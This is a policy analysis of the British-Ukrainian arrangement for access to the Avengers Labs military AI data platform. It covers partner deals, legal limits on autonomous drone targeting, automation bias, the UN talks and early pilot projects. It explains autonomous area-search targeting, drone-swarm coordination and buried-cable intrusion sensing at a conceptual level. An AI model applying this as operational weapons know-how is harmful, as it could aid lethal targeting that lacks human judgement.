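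There are also good reasons to doubt that the SCALP decision was payment for access to Avengers Labs. Britain and Ukraine had promised to speed up the exchange of defence data in March, five months before the missile announcement. Britain had also been giving Ukraine weapons for years without getting access to Avengers Labs. SCALP is a joint British and French missile (Britain calls its version Storm Shadow), so assembly in Ukraine presumably needs French consent too, which makes the decision an awkward payment in a purely British deal. DroneXL described the components as "declassified", but Britain agreed that MBDA could release classified information, which is different from making it public. Unless an official says otherwise, the SCALP decision is best regarded as separate British support that may have created goodwill.

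### Whether Britain was first

The British government says Britain is the first foreign partner on Avengers Labs, which matches what the Ukrainian ministry announced in September. It went too far that month when Wes Streeting spoke of "world-first access to real battlefield data" and officials in London said that Kyiv had never before opened its wartime data to an outside government. Livingstone, who reported both statements, added that Ukraine had already shared AI training data from combat with allies, and that the new element was access to the system for training models.

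Germany signed a memorandum on defence data with Ukraine in April 2026, four months before Burnham came to Kyiv. According to Antoniuk, German partners were to get battlefield information from DELTA and other military systems to train and improve AI models. So a German company may have been using Ukrainian combat data before any British company could log in to Avengers Labs.

Denmark joined the platform after Britain. On 17 November its defence minister, Jeppe Bruus, and his Ukrainian counterpart, Yevhenii Khmara, signed a declaration on AI, which Singsit called a letter of intent. Nordic Defence Sector's *Denmark gains access to Ukraine’s Avengers Labs AI platform* (2026) reported that the Danish armed forces also signed an agreement on access to Avengers Labs. Resolution No. 310 would lead one to expect this pairing of a political text with a working agreement.

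| Partner | Date of signing | What the partner was promised |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | April 2026 | Battlefield data from DELTA and other systems, for training AI models |
| Britain | 24 August 2026 | Access to Avengers Labs for British companies and researchers |
| Denmark | 17 November 2026 | Access to Avengers Labs for the Danish armed forces, with companies and research institutions to be invited |

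The United States is not on the list. In July it signed a statement of intent with Ukraine on testing Ukrainian drones and eventually producing them together, but DroneXL noted in August that the statement did not grant access to any data archives.

Receiving data and joining the platform are different benefits. A partner that receives copies can inspect every image, correct the labels, combine the frames with its own and train as many models as it likes. Ukraine can't take the copies back, but the data become outdated. A partner on the platform gets new frames and can test its models there, but it relies on Ukraine for both. Fedorov said only that Germany was gaining "access", so the Germans may have copies or may be working under restrictions of their own. If they have copies, Germany holds something that Britain doesn't, regardless of which country signed first.

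Under the Danish arrangement, the armed forces will do the work through a new AI centre, training some models themselves and developing others with Ukraine, whereas in Britain private companies come first. Ownership and resale should be easier to settle in the Danish case, at least until Danish companies join, because a state that trains a model for its own army has less reason to sell it. Nordic Defence Sector describes the Danish access as "direct", but this must mean access to the platform, since Resolution No. 310 rules out the kind of direct access that would let a user copy the database.

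Britain was the only foreign partner for 12 weeks after the signing in Kyiv. Being first may have given it some goodwill and a chance to shape how Ukraine treats foreign partners on the platform, but it gave Britain no lasting privilege because the licences are non-exclusive.

### How more partners affect Ukraine's position

Ukraine can offer the same frames to Britain, Denmark and ten more countries and still have them all, so DroneXL's description of Ukraine spending its data "like a currency" is misleading. A government might have paid a great deal to be the only foreign one with such models, but Ukraine can no longer sell that exclusivity.

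Ukraine was unlikely to want an exclusive deal. A single buyer could have dropped the partnership after an election and left Ukraine with nothing. With several partners, Ukraine depends less on any one government, can compare what they offer, and can put more teams to work on the same problem. But the terms it gives one country will influence what the next one asks for, so if Britain pays no fee, Denmark is unlikely to offer one.

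The risk of a leak also rises with every new user, and Ukraine bears most of the harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that each company has a 1% chance per year of losing a model to Russian intelligence, independently of the others. The chance of at least one loss in a year is then about 11% with 12 companies and about 34% with 42, which is roughly the present Ukrainian users plus a full set of British ones. The true figures could be much lower or higher.

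Partners could also pool their results. If Britain, Denmark and Germany each had a good detector and shared it with the rest of NATO, other members would have less reason to negotiate with Ukraine. The non-binding veto in the British declaration would do little to stop this, so Ukraine's steady supply of new frames protects it better.

Ukraine already uses access to its arms to draw countries into wider deals. Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine introduces a special mechanism for arms exports* explains that the July export rules simplify the procedure for buying Ukrainian arms for states that have signed "Drone Deals", Ukraine's name for agreements to jointly develop and make drones and other defence technology. DroneXL reported in July that Kyiv was negotiating security agreements with seven NATO countries. The more subjects such talks cover, the more a country has to lose by treating Ukraine badly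 over data.

On balance, wider access probably strengthens Ukraine's position while the war lasts. After a ceasefire, far fewer new frames would come in, and the existing ones would lose value as armies changed their equipment. Ukraine will have less to offer later, so it has good reason to trade now and to secure, before its partners' models leave the platform, a licence clause that gives it the right to use them.

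## Will people still decide what is attacked?

When Ukraine's Ministry of Defence opened Avengers Labs to Ukrainian companies in August 2026, it named two common uses for the models. One is terminal guidance to a target an operator has picked. In the other, a drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The ministry expects such uses to gradually reduce the need for continuous manual control.

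### What the person decides

Before terminal guidance takes over, the pilot has looked at a particular vehicle and decided to attack it. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, so the scene has little time to change. The software can still start tracking the wrong object, but that is an error in carrying out the pilot's decision.

Before an area search, the person decides where the drone will look, for how long and for what kinds of object. They can't judge the target, because nobody has found one yet. During a half-hour search, a civilian car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could drive from 25 kilometres away into an area that was empty when they last checked.

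The ministry did not explain what it meant by "mission logic". The drone may send back a picture and wait for approval, in which case a person still chooses the target. Or it may attack anything the model labels a tank with a high enough score. That would make it an autonomous weapon by the definition in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC warns that users of such weapons probably won't know who or what they will hit.

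Both versions could use the same drone and the same model, with one setting changed. An inspector who saw every frame in Avengers Labs, and every model trained there, still couldn't tell whether people would choose the targets.

Jamming makes that setting matter more. A drone needs a working radio link to request approval, so its designers must decide what it does when no answer comes. It could turn back, land, or attack anyway. This choice arises when human contact is limited, and the first British competition is for models that keep working in those conditions.

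Britain has described its own interest more cautiously. The defence source who spoke to Janes mentioned "decision support and target identification functions". Software with these functions can inform an officer who then decides whether to attack, but a drone searching an area by itself also has to identify targets. The source did not specify whether the software would run on an analyst's computer or on a drone. The source was also describing what Britain was considering in August, and other uses could follow.

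### What the law requires of an attacker

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions. Britain, Ukraine and Russia are parties to it. It applies to the people who plan and carry out an attack, whatever weapon they use.

The first rule, distinction, allows an attacker to aim only at combatants and military objects. If he doubts whether someone is a civilian, he must treat that person as one. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that it understood "doubt" here to mean substantial doubt, and that the rule did not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. A detector gives a confidence score, so someone has to decide before the flight how high the score must be for an attack. These scores are an imperfect guide because image models often give higher scores than their accuracy justifies, especially on scenes unlike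 those in their training data.

Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A tank parked beside a block of flats may be off limits if it is far from the fighting, but not if it is firing on soldiers from the same spot. The detector would draw the same box around the tank in both cases, but a commander needs to know who is in the building and how the tank is affecting the battle, and most of that isn't visible in the image.

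He may be able to judge some of this in advance. If all civilians have left a strip of land along the front, he can reasonably expect an area search there to find only soldiers and their equipment. He could be much less sure of that in a town or on a road that villagers still use.

The protocol also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Nobody can call off a drone that has lost its link, so the commander has to take precautions before launch, for example by limiting the area and duration of its search, or by making it disarm itself when the search ends.

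None of these rules mentions autonomy, and lawyers disagree about how they apply to autonomous weapons. Some read the duties as falling on human beings, so a person must make the judgements about each target. Others think a commander who knows the weapon and the area well enough can make those judgements for a whole search at once. An area search without approval would nearly always be unlawful on the first reading but could be lawful on the second.

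### A wounded soldier labelled "infantry"

Suppose a drone is searching a tree line, and its model draws a box around a man lying in a shallow trench and labels him "infantry" with a score of 93%. He is a Russian rifleman with a shattered leg, barely conscious. The label is correct, but attacking him would be unlawful. The law protects surrendering and badly wounded soldiers as long as they do nothing hostile and don't try to escape.

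A more accurate detector would recognise soldiers more reliably, but it would not show whether a soldier is out of the fight. Developers would need a separate label for that, and annotators could seldom apply it from one frame, because a man lying still may be wounded, dead, asleep or taking cover. Several minutes of video would help, as would knowing what he did next.

Even a model trained with such a label would make mistakes. Suppose it recognises 80% of the soldiers who can no longer fight and wrongly classes 5% of the others as unable to fight. If 40 of 1,000 soldiers in view were wounded or surrendering, drones using the model would treat eight of the 40 as targets and spare 48 soldiers who were still fighting. A commander under attack might ask for a setting that spares fewer fighters, but this would also put more wounded and surrendering soldiers at risk.

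A human pilot can sometimes recognise a surrender that a detector might miss. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier in a trench gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to live. The Ukrainians watching the video dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to their lines. A detector would probably have labelled him "infantry" the whole way. But a human pilot doesn't guarantee restraint, and videos from this war also show drones attacking men who appear to be helpless.

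A commander could avoid most of the problem by letting the drone search only for vehicles. This is close to what the UN and the ICRC called for in August 2026, when they urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the operator cannot predict, according to *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) from the legal news service JURIST. Such a ban wouldn't require Ukraine to delete the infantry frames from Avengers Labs. A drone needs to recognise people to break off an attack on a truck when someone is standing next to it.

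### Reviewing a model as a weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out this review itself and doesn't have to publish or share the result. In Britain, military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre in Shrivenham do the reviews.

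A detector is clearly part of a weapon if it guides an armed drone. It may not count as a weapon if it marks video for an analyst, although "means or method of warfare" is a broad phrase. For a detector that guides a drone, the reviewers would need to know what the drone does with each label, how often the detector mislabels objects, and in what conditions it stops working. They would learn almost nothing about wrong attacks from the Ukrainian ministry's published figure of 70% of targets detected.

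To be 95% sure that a model mistakes a surrendering soldier for a fighter less than once in 100 times, reviewers need to test it on about 300 varied scenes of surrender without a mistake. The combat video probably contains few clear surrenders, so British soldiers might have to act them out on a training ground. The test would then show how the model responds to actors, which may differ from how it responds to soldiers who are really surrendering.

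British soldiers can retrain Dstl's ANVIL software within a day, and the new version may behave in unintended ways. Lawyers could not keep up if they had to review every retrained model as a new weapon, but if they reviewed none, their approval would soon apply only to a model no longer in use. One practical answer is to approve limits on retraining in advance. Soldiers could then add a new type of tank without another legal review, provided the model again passed a fixed set of tests, but they would need a new review to add people as targets.

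Each country has to review the weapons it adopts. If a British company trains a model that both armies use, Britain and Ukraine must each still do their own review, though they could share the test results.

### British and Ukrainian rules

In its 2022 policy "Ambitious, safe, responsible", Britain's defence ministry opposes weapons that would operate without "context-appropriate human involvement" and says human responsibility for AI cannot be removed, however autonomous a system is. People can exercise control by setting a system's operating limits beforehand, without supervising it live. By that definition, an area search could be under human control even though nobody approved the target. The campaigners' test of meaningful control is stricter because it also requires the person in charge to understand how the weapon works.

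In 2023 the ministry told a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The committee recommended that the government adopt a definition of such weapons, but the government declined. Without one, it is not clear exactly which weapons the assurance covers. A minister could call a drone "partly autonomous" because an officer had drawn its search area on a map, while the ICRC would call it autonomous.

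The working rules are in JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that the ministry published in November 2024. It turns the five ethical principles of the 2022 policy (human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability) into duties for people who buy, build and use defence AI. Teams must assess the ethical risks and test each system throughout its working life, and parts of the ministry must appoint senior officers responsible for AI. Ministers can change this internal policy without a vote in Parliament. The directive governs British defence, so it would not bind Ukrainian commanders using a model that a British company supplied only to Ukraine.

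Ukraine's rules are less clear. The Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi covered the platform's opening to partners in March 2026 in *Ukraine Permits Partners to Develop AI Based on Its Own Data*. The article reported that the defence ministry had recently approved a Concept for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Armed Forces, but it gave only the title and did not report whether the Concept requires a person to approve each target. Mykhailo Fedorov spoke that month about systems that help people decide, which implies that people will still make decisions but does not show which ones.

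Both countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Its signatories are supposed to carry out legal reviews and train their personnel not to rely on AI too readily. The declaration isn't binding and doesn't forbid autonomous weapons.

### What the declaration adds

The declaration, as published by the Prime Minister's Office, does not mention human control or humanitarian law. It mentions autonomous systems twice, once as something that is changing war and once as part of the "AI-driven Armed Forces" that the two leaders want to build.

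The words "safe, responsible" in the agreement's preamble match the title of the 2022 British policy, so British officials may well have had its principles in mind. But Ukraine did not adopt that policy by signing, and because the words are not defined, they commit neither side to any specific rule.

"Joint assurance" is more practical, because the two sides could agree on common tests, share the results and decide how much evidence a model needs before a unit may use it. Tests that covered civilian vehicles, surrendering soldiers and lost radio links could do more for human control than another statement of principle. But the two sides could also limit the tests to whether a model finds tanks. The declaration leaves open what the tests would cover, who would run them and whether a failed test would keep a model out of use.

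Each country remains bound by humanitarian law, which the declaration could not have weakened even if the leaders had wanted it to.

### Automation bias

Critics doubt that people will really decide what is attacked, even when an officer has to approve every attack. They point to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes and stop looking for signs that it is wrong.

In a 1999 experiment, the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues gave volunteers a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, usually correctly. They did worse at monitoring than the volunteers without it. They missed events the computer didn't flag, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

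In March 2003 an American Patriot air defence battery near the border of Kuwait and Iraq classified a returning Royal Air Force Tornado as an enemy missile, and the battery's crew fired, killing both men on board. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. The aircraft's identification equipment also seems to have failed, so the crew lacked a signal that might have alerted them to the mistake. The crew made the final decision, but they had almost nothing to base it on except the machine's classification.

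An analyst using a detector could end up in the same position. If the software marks 120 possible targets an hour, he has 30 seconds for each. After the software has been right many times in a row, he will probably spend less time checking the next target. Armies can counter this by asking him to name the object before he sees the software's label, or by occasionally inserting false detections to see if he catches them.

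Software makes the whole system worse only if the person and the software together make more mistakes than the person alone. Automation bias doesn't prove that they do, because a tired analyst without help also misses things, and Skitka's volunteers were not soldiers.

### Opaque models and unclear responsibility

The president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, argued in 2024 that "opaque machine learning algorithms" must not control force in war. Nobody can read a rule for recognising tanks out of a model's millions of weights. Engineers can highlight the parts of a picture that affected a result, and may find that the model relied on tracks in the mud, but they still can't reliably predict what it would do on gravel.

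There is good evidence that such models can fail in ways their users don't expect. In the fog experiment described earlier, a drone detector lost much of its accuracy in fog that might barely have worried a pilot. Developers can deal with some of these failures by testing. People fly safely in aircraft whose control systems they don't understand, because engineers have tested those systems in the conditions the aircraft will meet. On a battlefield, though, the other side is trying to create conditions that nobody has tested.

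A human pilot may also not know why he mistook a tractor for a gun. But a court can question him, compare his account with the video and punish him if he was reckless.

Suppose an area-search drone carrying a British-trained model kills a farmer on his tractor. The Ukrainian commander believed that the farmers had left, and the company had tested the model honestly. Two years earlier, an annotator had mislabelled several tractors under netting as howitzers. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and none of these people meant to kill a civilian. Ukraine as a state would still be responsible if the attack broke the law, so the family might get compensation without anyone standing trial.

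This is a legal argument more than a finding from cases, since no court is known to have convicted or acquitted anyone over a target that an autonomous weapon chose. Ordinary weapons also kill civilians through honest mistakes for which nobody goes to prison. The particular danger with a long chain of companies and officials is that each can reasonably assume someone else checked. JSP 936 is meant to prevent this by having responsible people named in advance. A joint project would need such people named in both governments.

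### Whether AI makes war easier to start

States that supported a 2025 UN resolution on autonomous weapons expressed concern about "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The UN and the ICRC similarly warned in their August 2026 appeal against weapons "that make it easier to wage war". A government that can send machines has fewer deaths to justify to its own public, so it may choose force more readily.

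There is little evidence for this. American governments used armed drones for years in places such as Pakistan and Yemen, where they would probably not have sent large numbers of troops, but people flew those drones and chose the targets. That history suggests that remote weapons make governments more willing to use force, but it is unclear how much autonomy would add to that effect.

The argument also has little force for Ukraine, which did not choose this war. It applies better to Britain, which might one day use models from Avengers Labs in a conflict it could have stayed out of.

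### The case for letting software help

Better identification could spare civilians. A pilot with a poor picture and a few seconds to decide will sometimes mistake a van for an army truck, and a good model might catch the error. It could also abort an attack when a person or an ambulance appears, if it has learned to recognise them. But neither government has published a comparison of mistaken attacks with and without the software.

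Reducing mistakes per attack doesn't necessarily reduce civilian deaths. If software halves the share of attacks that hit the wrong object but lets the same unit attack three times as often, the number of wrong hits rises by half. But the extra attacks may also stop Russian units that would have killed civilians.

Supporters can also point out that a jammed drone without AI is out of control too. If the pilot loses the link in the final dive, an armed drone keeps falling and may land on whatever is below. Terminal guidance takes it to the vehicle the pilot chose, so the software gives his decision more effect. This argument seems convincing for terminal guidance, and it explains why even people who worry about autonomous weapons often worry less about this use.

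Jamming is a much weaker argument for letting drones search an area and choose targets without human approval. A jammed drone usually comes down near where it lost contact, whereas a searching drone flies on and picks a new target. Fibre-optic cable also avoids jamming, though it limits the drone's range and can snag on trees.

### The talks at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

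On 25 August 2026, the day after the signing in Kyiv, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Spoljaric warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", which they described as machines targeting humans autonomously. The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reported that they wanted negotiations on a binding treaty to begin at once. The timing was related to a meeting in Geneva the following week, not to Avengers Labs.

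At that meeting, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to the AFP report *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026). The text was supposed to prepare for treaty talks, and the convention's review conference in November then had to decide whether to open them.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed over the last days of the talks. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday, states had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". Friday brought a proposal for a "framework protocol", which few delegates seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still called for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", though no longer necessarily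 a binding one. Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate", and both had been removed by half past three.

The states agreed instead that a group of experts would spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an instrument. The states will decide whether it is binding after the group finishes drafting. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted it. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

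Russia's opposition has been consistent in UN votes on autonomous weapons, while Ukraine's position has shifted:

| Vote | For, against, abstaining | UK | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | For or not voting | For or not voting | Against |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166, 3, 15 | For | Abstained | Against |
| Committee, November 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | For | Not voting | Against |
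| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | For or not voting | For or not voting | Against |

The totals for 2023 come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, and those for 2024 from Human Rights Watch (2024). The United Nations record of the November 2025 committee vote lists Britain in favour and does not list Ukraine as voting for, voting against or abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names only the states that opposed the resolution or abstained in the 1 December vote, and neither Britain nor Ukraine is among them. In 2026, 163 states supported the next resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

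A vote in favour commits a government to little. The 2025 resolution asked states to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", but it did not start any negotiations. Britain could support that and still maintain, as it has for years, that existing law is enough. Public UN records of the vote contain no explanation from Ukraine for its silence in the committee. Ukraine probably did not want to encourage limits on weapons that it may need, or to vote alongside Russia against them.

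Ukraine was more willing to support a broader text, the 2025 resolution on AI in the military domain, which it co-sponsored with Britain. That resolution set up informal discussions in Geneva and did not affect who chooses a drone's targets. Russia and the United States voted against this resolution too. Britain opposed a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, although it had already promised to keep such control over its own nuclear weapons. Votes on these texts are evidently a poor guide to what a government will do with its weapons.

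Løvold concluded that states wanting real limits would have to pursue them outside the CCW. A group of governments did this in the 1990s, negotiating a separate ban on anti-personnel mines after the CCW failed to produce one. Ukraine joined that treaty, but Russia did not. In 2025 Ukraine decided to stop applying it, arguing that Russia's freedom to use mines put Ukrainian forces at a disadvantage. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia could meet the same objection.

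## Has the declaration led to results?

Burnham and Zelenskyy promised in the declaration to make further arrangements "within the next few months". By early December 2026 a little over three months had passed, so they had not clearly missed that loose deadline. The British government announced pilot projects on the day of the signing. The main step since then came on 25 September, when Britain invited companies to compete for access to Avengers Labs.

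### The pilots with three start-ups

The Prime Minister's Office announced that "several pilot projects" had been rolled out with Sintela of Bristol, Mind Foundry of Oxford and Skyral of London. It described only two, a security system using buried fibre-optic cable and research on low-power AI chips. Rozouvan reported that three days later a defence source also said there were two and that more were planned. Neither the office nor the source said which company does what. Resilience Media (2026) wrote that "the startups" would develop the chips, which could mean all three.

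"Rolled out" overstates the progress. Further down, the press release describes the cable system as "about to be rolled out" at a British defence site, and the two countries will only "explore" the chips.

The cable project must also have been under way before the leaders signed, because a trial at a military site takes more than a few hours to prepare. This fits the declaration's rule that existing work has priority. The cable trial is the most advanced work the government announced, but it is therefore weak evidence that the declaration has led to results.

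### How a buried cable detects footsteps

The press release does not explain the technique, but it is probably distributed acoustic sensing, the usual way to turn a long fibre-optic cable into a sensor. A laser at one end sends short pulses of light down the cable. Tiny irregularities in the glass scatter a little of each pulse back to a detector beside the laser. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so light that returns after ten microseconds (millionths of a second) comes from one kilometre away. By timing the returns, the equipment can treat the cable as a row of separate sensors, each perhaps ten metres long.

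A footstep above the cable shakes the soil and stretches the glass very slightly. Light waves returning from different irregularities in that section overlap, and the movement changes how they add up. The returning light therefore gets a little brighter or dimmer from one pulse to the next, following the vibration of the ground. The buried part needs no electricity, and an intruder can't see it.

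At 1,000 pulses a second, a ten-kilometre cable round a base would produce a million readings every second. Nearly all would come from wind, rain, traffic and animals, and AI is useful for separating these from readings caused by people. A developer can plot the readings as a picture, with distance along the cable on one axis and time on the other. Rain appears along the whole cable at once, while digging stays in one place. Someone walking beside the fence at five kilometres an hour covers ten metres about every seven seconds, which shows up as a slanting line. A model can learn these patterns from labelled examples, much as a detector learns to recognise tanks.

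Whether guards can use such a system depends largely on how many false alarms it gives. In a hypothetical example, 2,000 harmless things disturb the cable each night. If the model mistakes one in 2,000 of them for an intruder, the guards get one false alarm a night. If it mistakes one in 200, they get ten and will soon stop hurrying to respond.

It is unclear which Ukrainian data would help. The material the two governments have described in Avengers Labs comes mainly from daylight and thermal cameras, and a model can't learn about vibrations in soil from pictures of tanks. Ukraine may have recordings from its own buried cables, or the British site may have cameras that check each alarm, with software trained on Ukrainian images. Either way, a successful trial would not necessarily show that access to Avengers Labs is useful.

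### Guarding bases against protesters

According to the press release, the cable system is meant to protect bases from "protestors and hostile actors trying to gain intelligence". The day after the signing, Williamson (2026) drew attention to this use in *Burnham to Use Ukrainian Military Tech to ‘Protect UK Bases From Protesters’*, published by the left-wing outlet Novara Media. She recalled a break-in at the air base RAF Brize Norton in the summer of 2025, when Palestine Action activists sprayed two aircraft with red paint to protest against Britain's role in Israel's war in Gaza. The government then banned Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation, the first time it had done this to a protest group.

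Williamson's criticism lies mostly in what she emphasised. She quoted no named opponent of the system and no government reply, so there has been less public argument than readers might infer from the headline.

It is still reasonable to object that the government lists people who oppose its policies alongside foreign spies, and plans to watch for both with data that Ukraine gathered while fighting an invasion. The government also hopes to use the system later at civilian sites such as airports, where many more members of the public would be near the cables.

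In the government's favour, breaking into an air base is a crime whatever the motive, and the Brize Norton raid showed that intruders could reach the aircraft. A cable that senses footsteps doesn't record faces or opinions. It also can't distinguish between protesters, spies and lost walkers, so "protestors" describes only some of the people the government expects to catch.

Inside the fence, the cable would mostly detect people who have no right to be there, but under a public path or the verge where demonstrators usually gather, it would also record lawful protest. The government did not name the site or describe the cable's route.

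### What low-power chips would do for drones

The Prime Minister's Office hopes the new chips will let machines operate for longer, respond faster and work where conventional systems perform poorly. The gain in operating time depends on what the machine is doing.

Suppose a small quadcopter has a 100 watt-hour battery and its motors use 300 watts. With a 15-watt computer, it can fly for about 19 minutes. Replacing that computer with a two-watt chip adds only about 50 seconds, because the motors use nearly all the energy. But if the same drone lands on a roof and watches a road with its motors off, the 15-watt computer alone would drain the battery in less than seven hours, while the two-watt chip could run for 50 hours. Low-power chips therefore suit drones that land and wait, ground robots that stand still for long periods, and sensors that soldiers leave behind.

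A chip that processes more frames per second would also help a drone steer. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone moves almost three metres between frames if its chip processes ten a second, and less than half a metre if it processes 60.

Engineers save power mainly by moving less data. Fetching a number from a separate memory chip can take more than a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it, so designers put memory next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Some chips also do most of their work only when the picture changes.

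The chip project is still only a plan to explore an idea, and a new chip usually takes years to get from design to mass production, so it would be unfair to expect a product within a few months. Neither Britain nor Ukraine has a factory that makes the most advanced chips, so they might have to have the chip made abroad, which would weaken the claim to "AI sovereignty" that Kanishka Narayan made for the partnership. The chip would also have to be cheap enough for attack drones that fly only once.

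### The competition of 25 September

The British government announced the September competition in a statement entitled "British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms". It invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses of the platform, Livingstone reported. YAC News' *British defence firms get access to Ukraine's Avengers Labs* (2026), an unsigned article on an activist website, lists four subjects for the proposals:

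- recognising targets autonomously
- distributing decisions among several machines
- carrying out a mission when communications are limited
- sharing information between different vehicles and sensors

Drone swarms need all four. If one person directs 20 drones over a jammed link, the drones have to divide the search area themselves and keep working when one crashes. They also have to compare what they see, or two drones filming the same tank from opposite sides may report two tanks.

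The annotated frames in Avengers Labs help most directly with recognising targets. They show what a tank looks like but contain little about how 20 drones should divide the work, so companies in the competition will need simulations and flight trials for that.

The timetable was quick for a defence project. Britain opened the competition 32 days after the signing, and Компьютерное Обозрение, relaying the Ukrainian defence ministry, reported that the selection would take a few weeks. Ukraine would then carry out its export-control checks. YAC News reports instead that those checks would take "a few weeks", which may be a misreading of the same announcement. If both stages took about a month, the first winners could have started training models in late November. All these reports date from September, before the selection was due to finish, so they don't include the winners' names.

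The September reports also mention no prize or budget. RAID, the British task force that runs the competition, has £100 million from the Defence Investment Plan, according to the government page *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*. But that money must cover all of RAID's work, including intelligence analysis, military planning and work on the electromagnetic spectrum. Access to the platform may be the only reward, and a start-up might struggle to pay its engineers for six months in return, though a large arms company could easily do so.

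The strongest official claim that the declaration is already working came from Wes Streeting on 15 October. He said at CSIS in Washington that Britain now had access to Avengers Labs data and that universities, researchers and technology companies were using it to develop AI together, according to Newsroom America's summary, *UK Defence Secretary Wes Streeting Calls for Renewed US-UK Defence Innovation Partnership* (2026).

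Streeting's statement came less than three weeks after the competition opened, and the winners could hardly have passed both the selection and the export checks by then. He may have meant other users, such as government researchers and their university partners, or he may have described a plan as if it had already been carried out. The summary does not name a university, a company or a model, so outsiders can't tell which.

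### A separate tender for drone vision models

Three weeks before the September competition opened, RAID sponsored another on a similar subject. In the British Ministry of Defence's *UK4 Notice* (2026), published on 3 September, the Defence AI Model Arena invited suppliers to develop computer vision for autonomous drones within a swarm. The Model Arena is a scheme in which the ministry compares companies' AI models by running them on military tasks. Stotles' *UK4 Notice* (2026), on a website that tracks public tenders, lists the value as £2.5 million and the closing date as 15 September.

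| | Model Arena | Avengers Labs competition |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 3 September | 25 September |
| Subject | Computer vision for drones used in land warfare | Drone swarms that cope with poor communications or no satellite navigation |
| Basis for choosing | How well a working model performs | Proposals for using the platform |
| Data | A test dataset, then data and feedback from exercises | Ukrainian battlefield data |
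| Next steps | Testing until 30 October, final stage in early 2027 | Selection within weeks, then Ukrainian export checks |

The Model Arena and the Ukrainian competition are probably separate. The Model Arena's closing date passed ten days before companies heard about the Ukrainian competition, and its notice does not mention Ukraine or Avengers Labs. The £2.5 million should therefore not be counted as money for the partnership.

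The two could still help each other. A company might do well in the Model Arena, win access to Avengers Labs and improve the same model there. RAID would then have the model's scores on a British test from before and after that work, which would be useful evidence if the test stayed the same.

### What the 2025 technology agreement led to

Britain had announced access to Ukrainian battlefield data once before. On 23 June 2025, Keir Starmer and Zelenskyy agreed in Downing Street to share military technology. According to ASDNews' *Front Line Drone Technology to Fuel UK* (2025), which reproduced the British announcement, "technology data sets" from the front would go into British production lines so companies could quickly design and build drones in large numbers. CUAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three year drone technology pact* reported that the agreement would last three years. The first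 industrial pilots were due within weeks, with full production over the following months and years.

The 2025 agreement was meant to give factories the information they needed to build drones that worked at the front, whereas Avengers Labs offers images for training software. But British companies were already supposed to receive Ukrainian data 14 months before Burnham went to Kyiv, which makes Streeting's "world-first access" sound even more exaggerated.

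The most visible sign of progress since June 2025 is the agreement to build Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, in Britain under licence. That agreement took almost nine months and was in place by March 2026. The 2025 agreement was meant to produce projects like this, although the two countries might have arranged this one anyway. The number of Octopus drones that British factories have delivered would be a better measure of success, because a licence alone does not supply Ukrainian soldiers with drones.

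After the same interval, the August declaration would reach a comparable stage in mid-May 2027. Software could move faster because it doesn't need a factory, but the companies have to pass export checks and learn to work with data they can't download. Any model for a drone then needs flight tests. CUAS Hub reported that drone designs in Ukraine change about every six weeks. At that rate, the drones at the front would have changed twice between the signing and early December.

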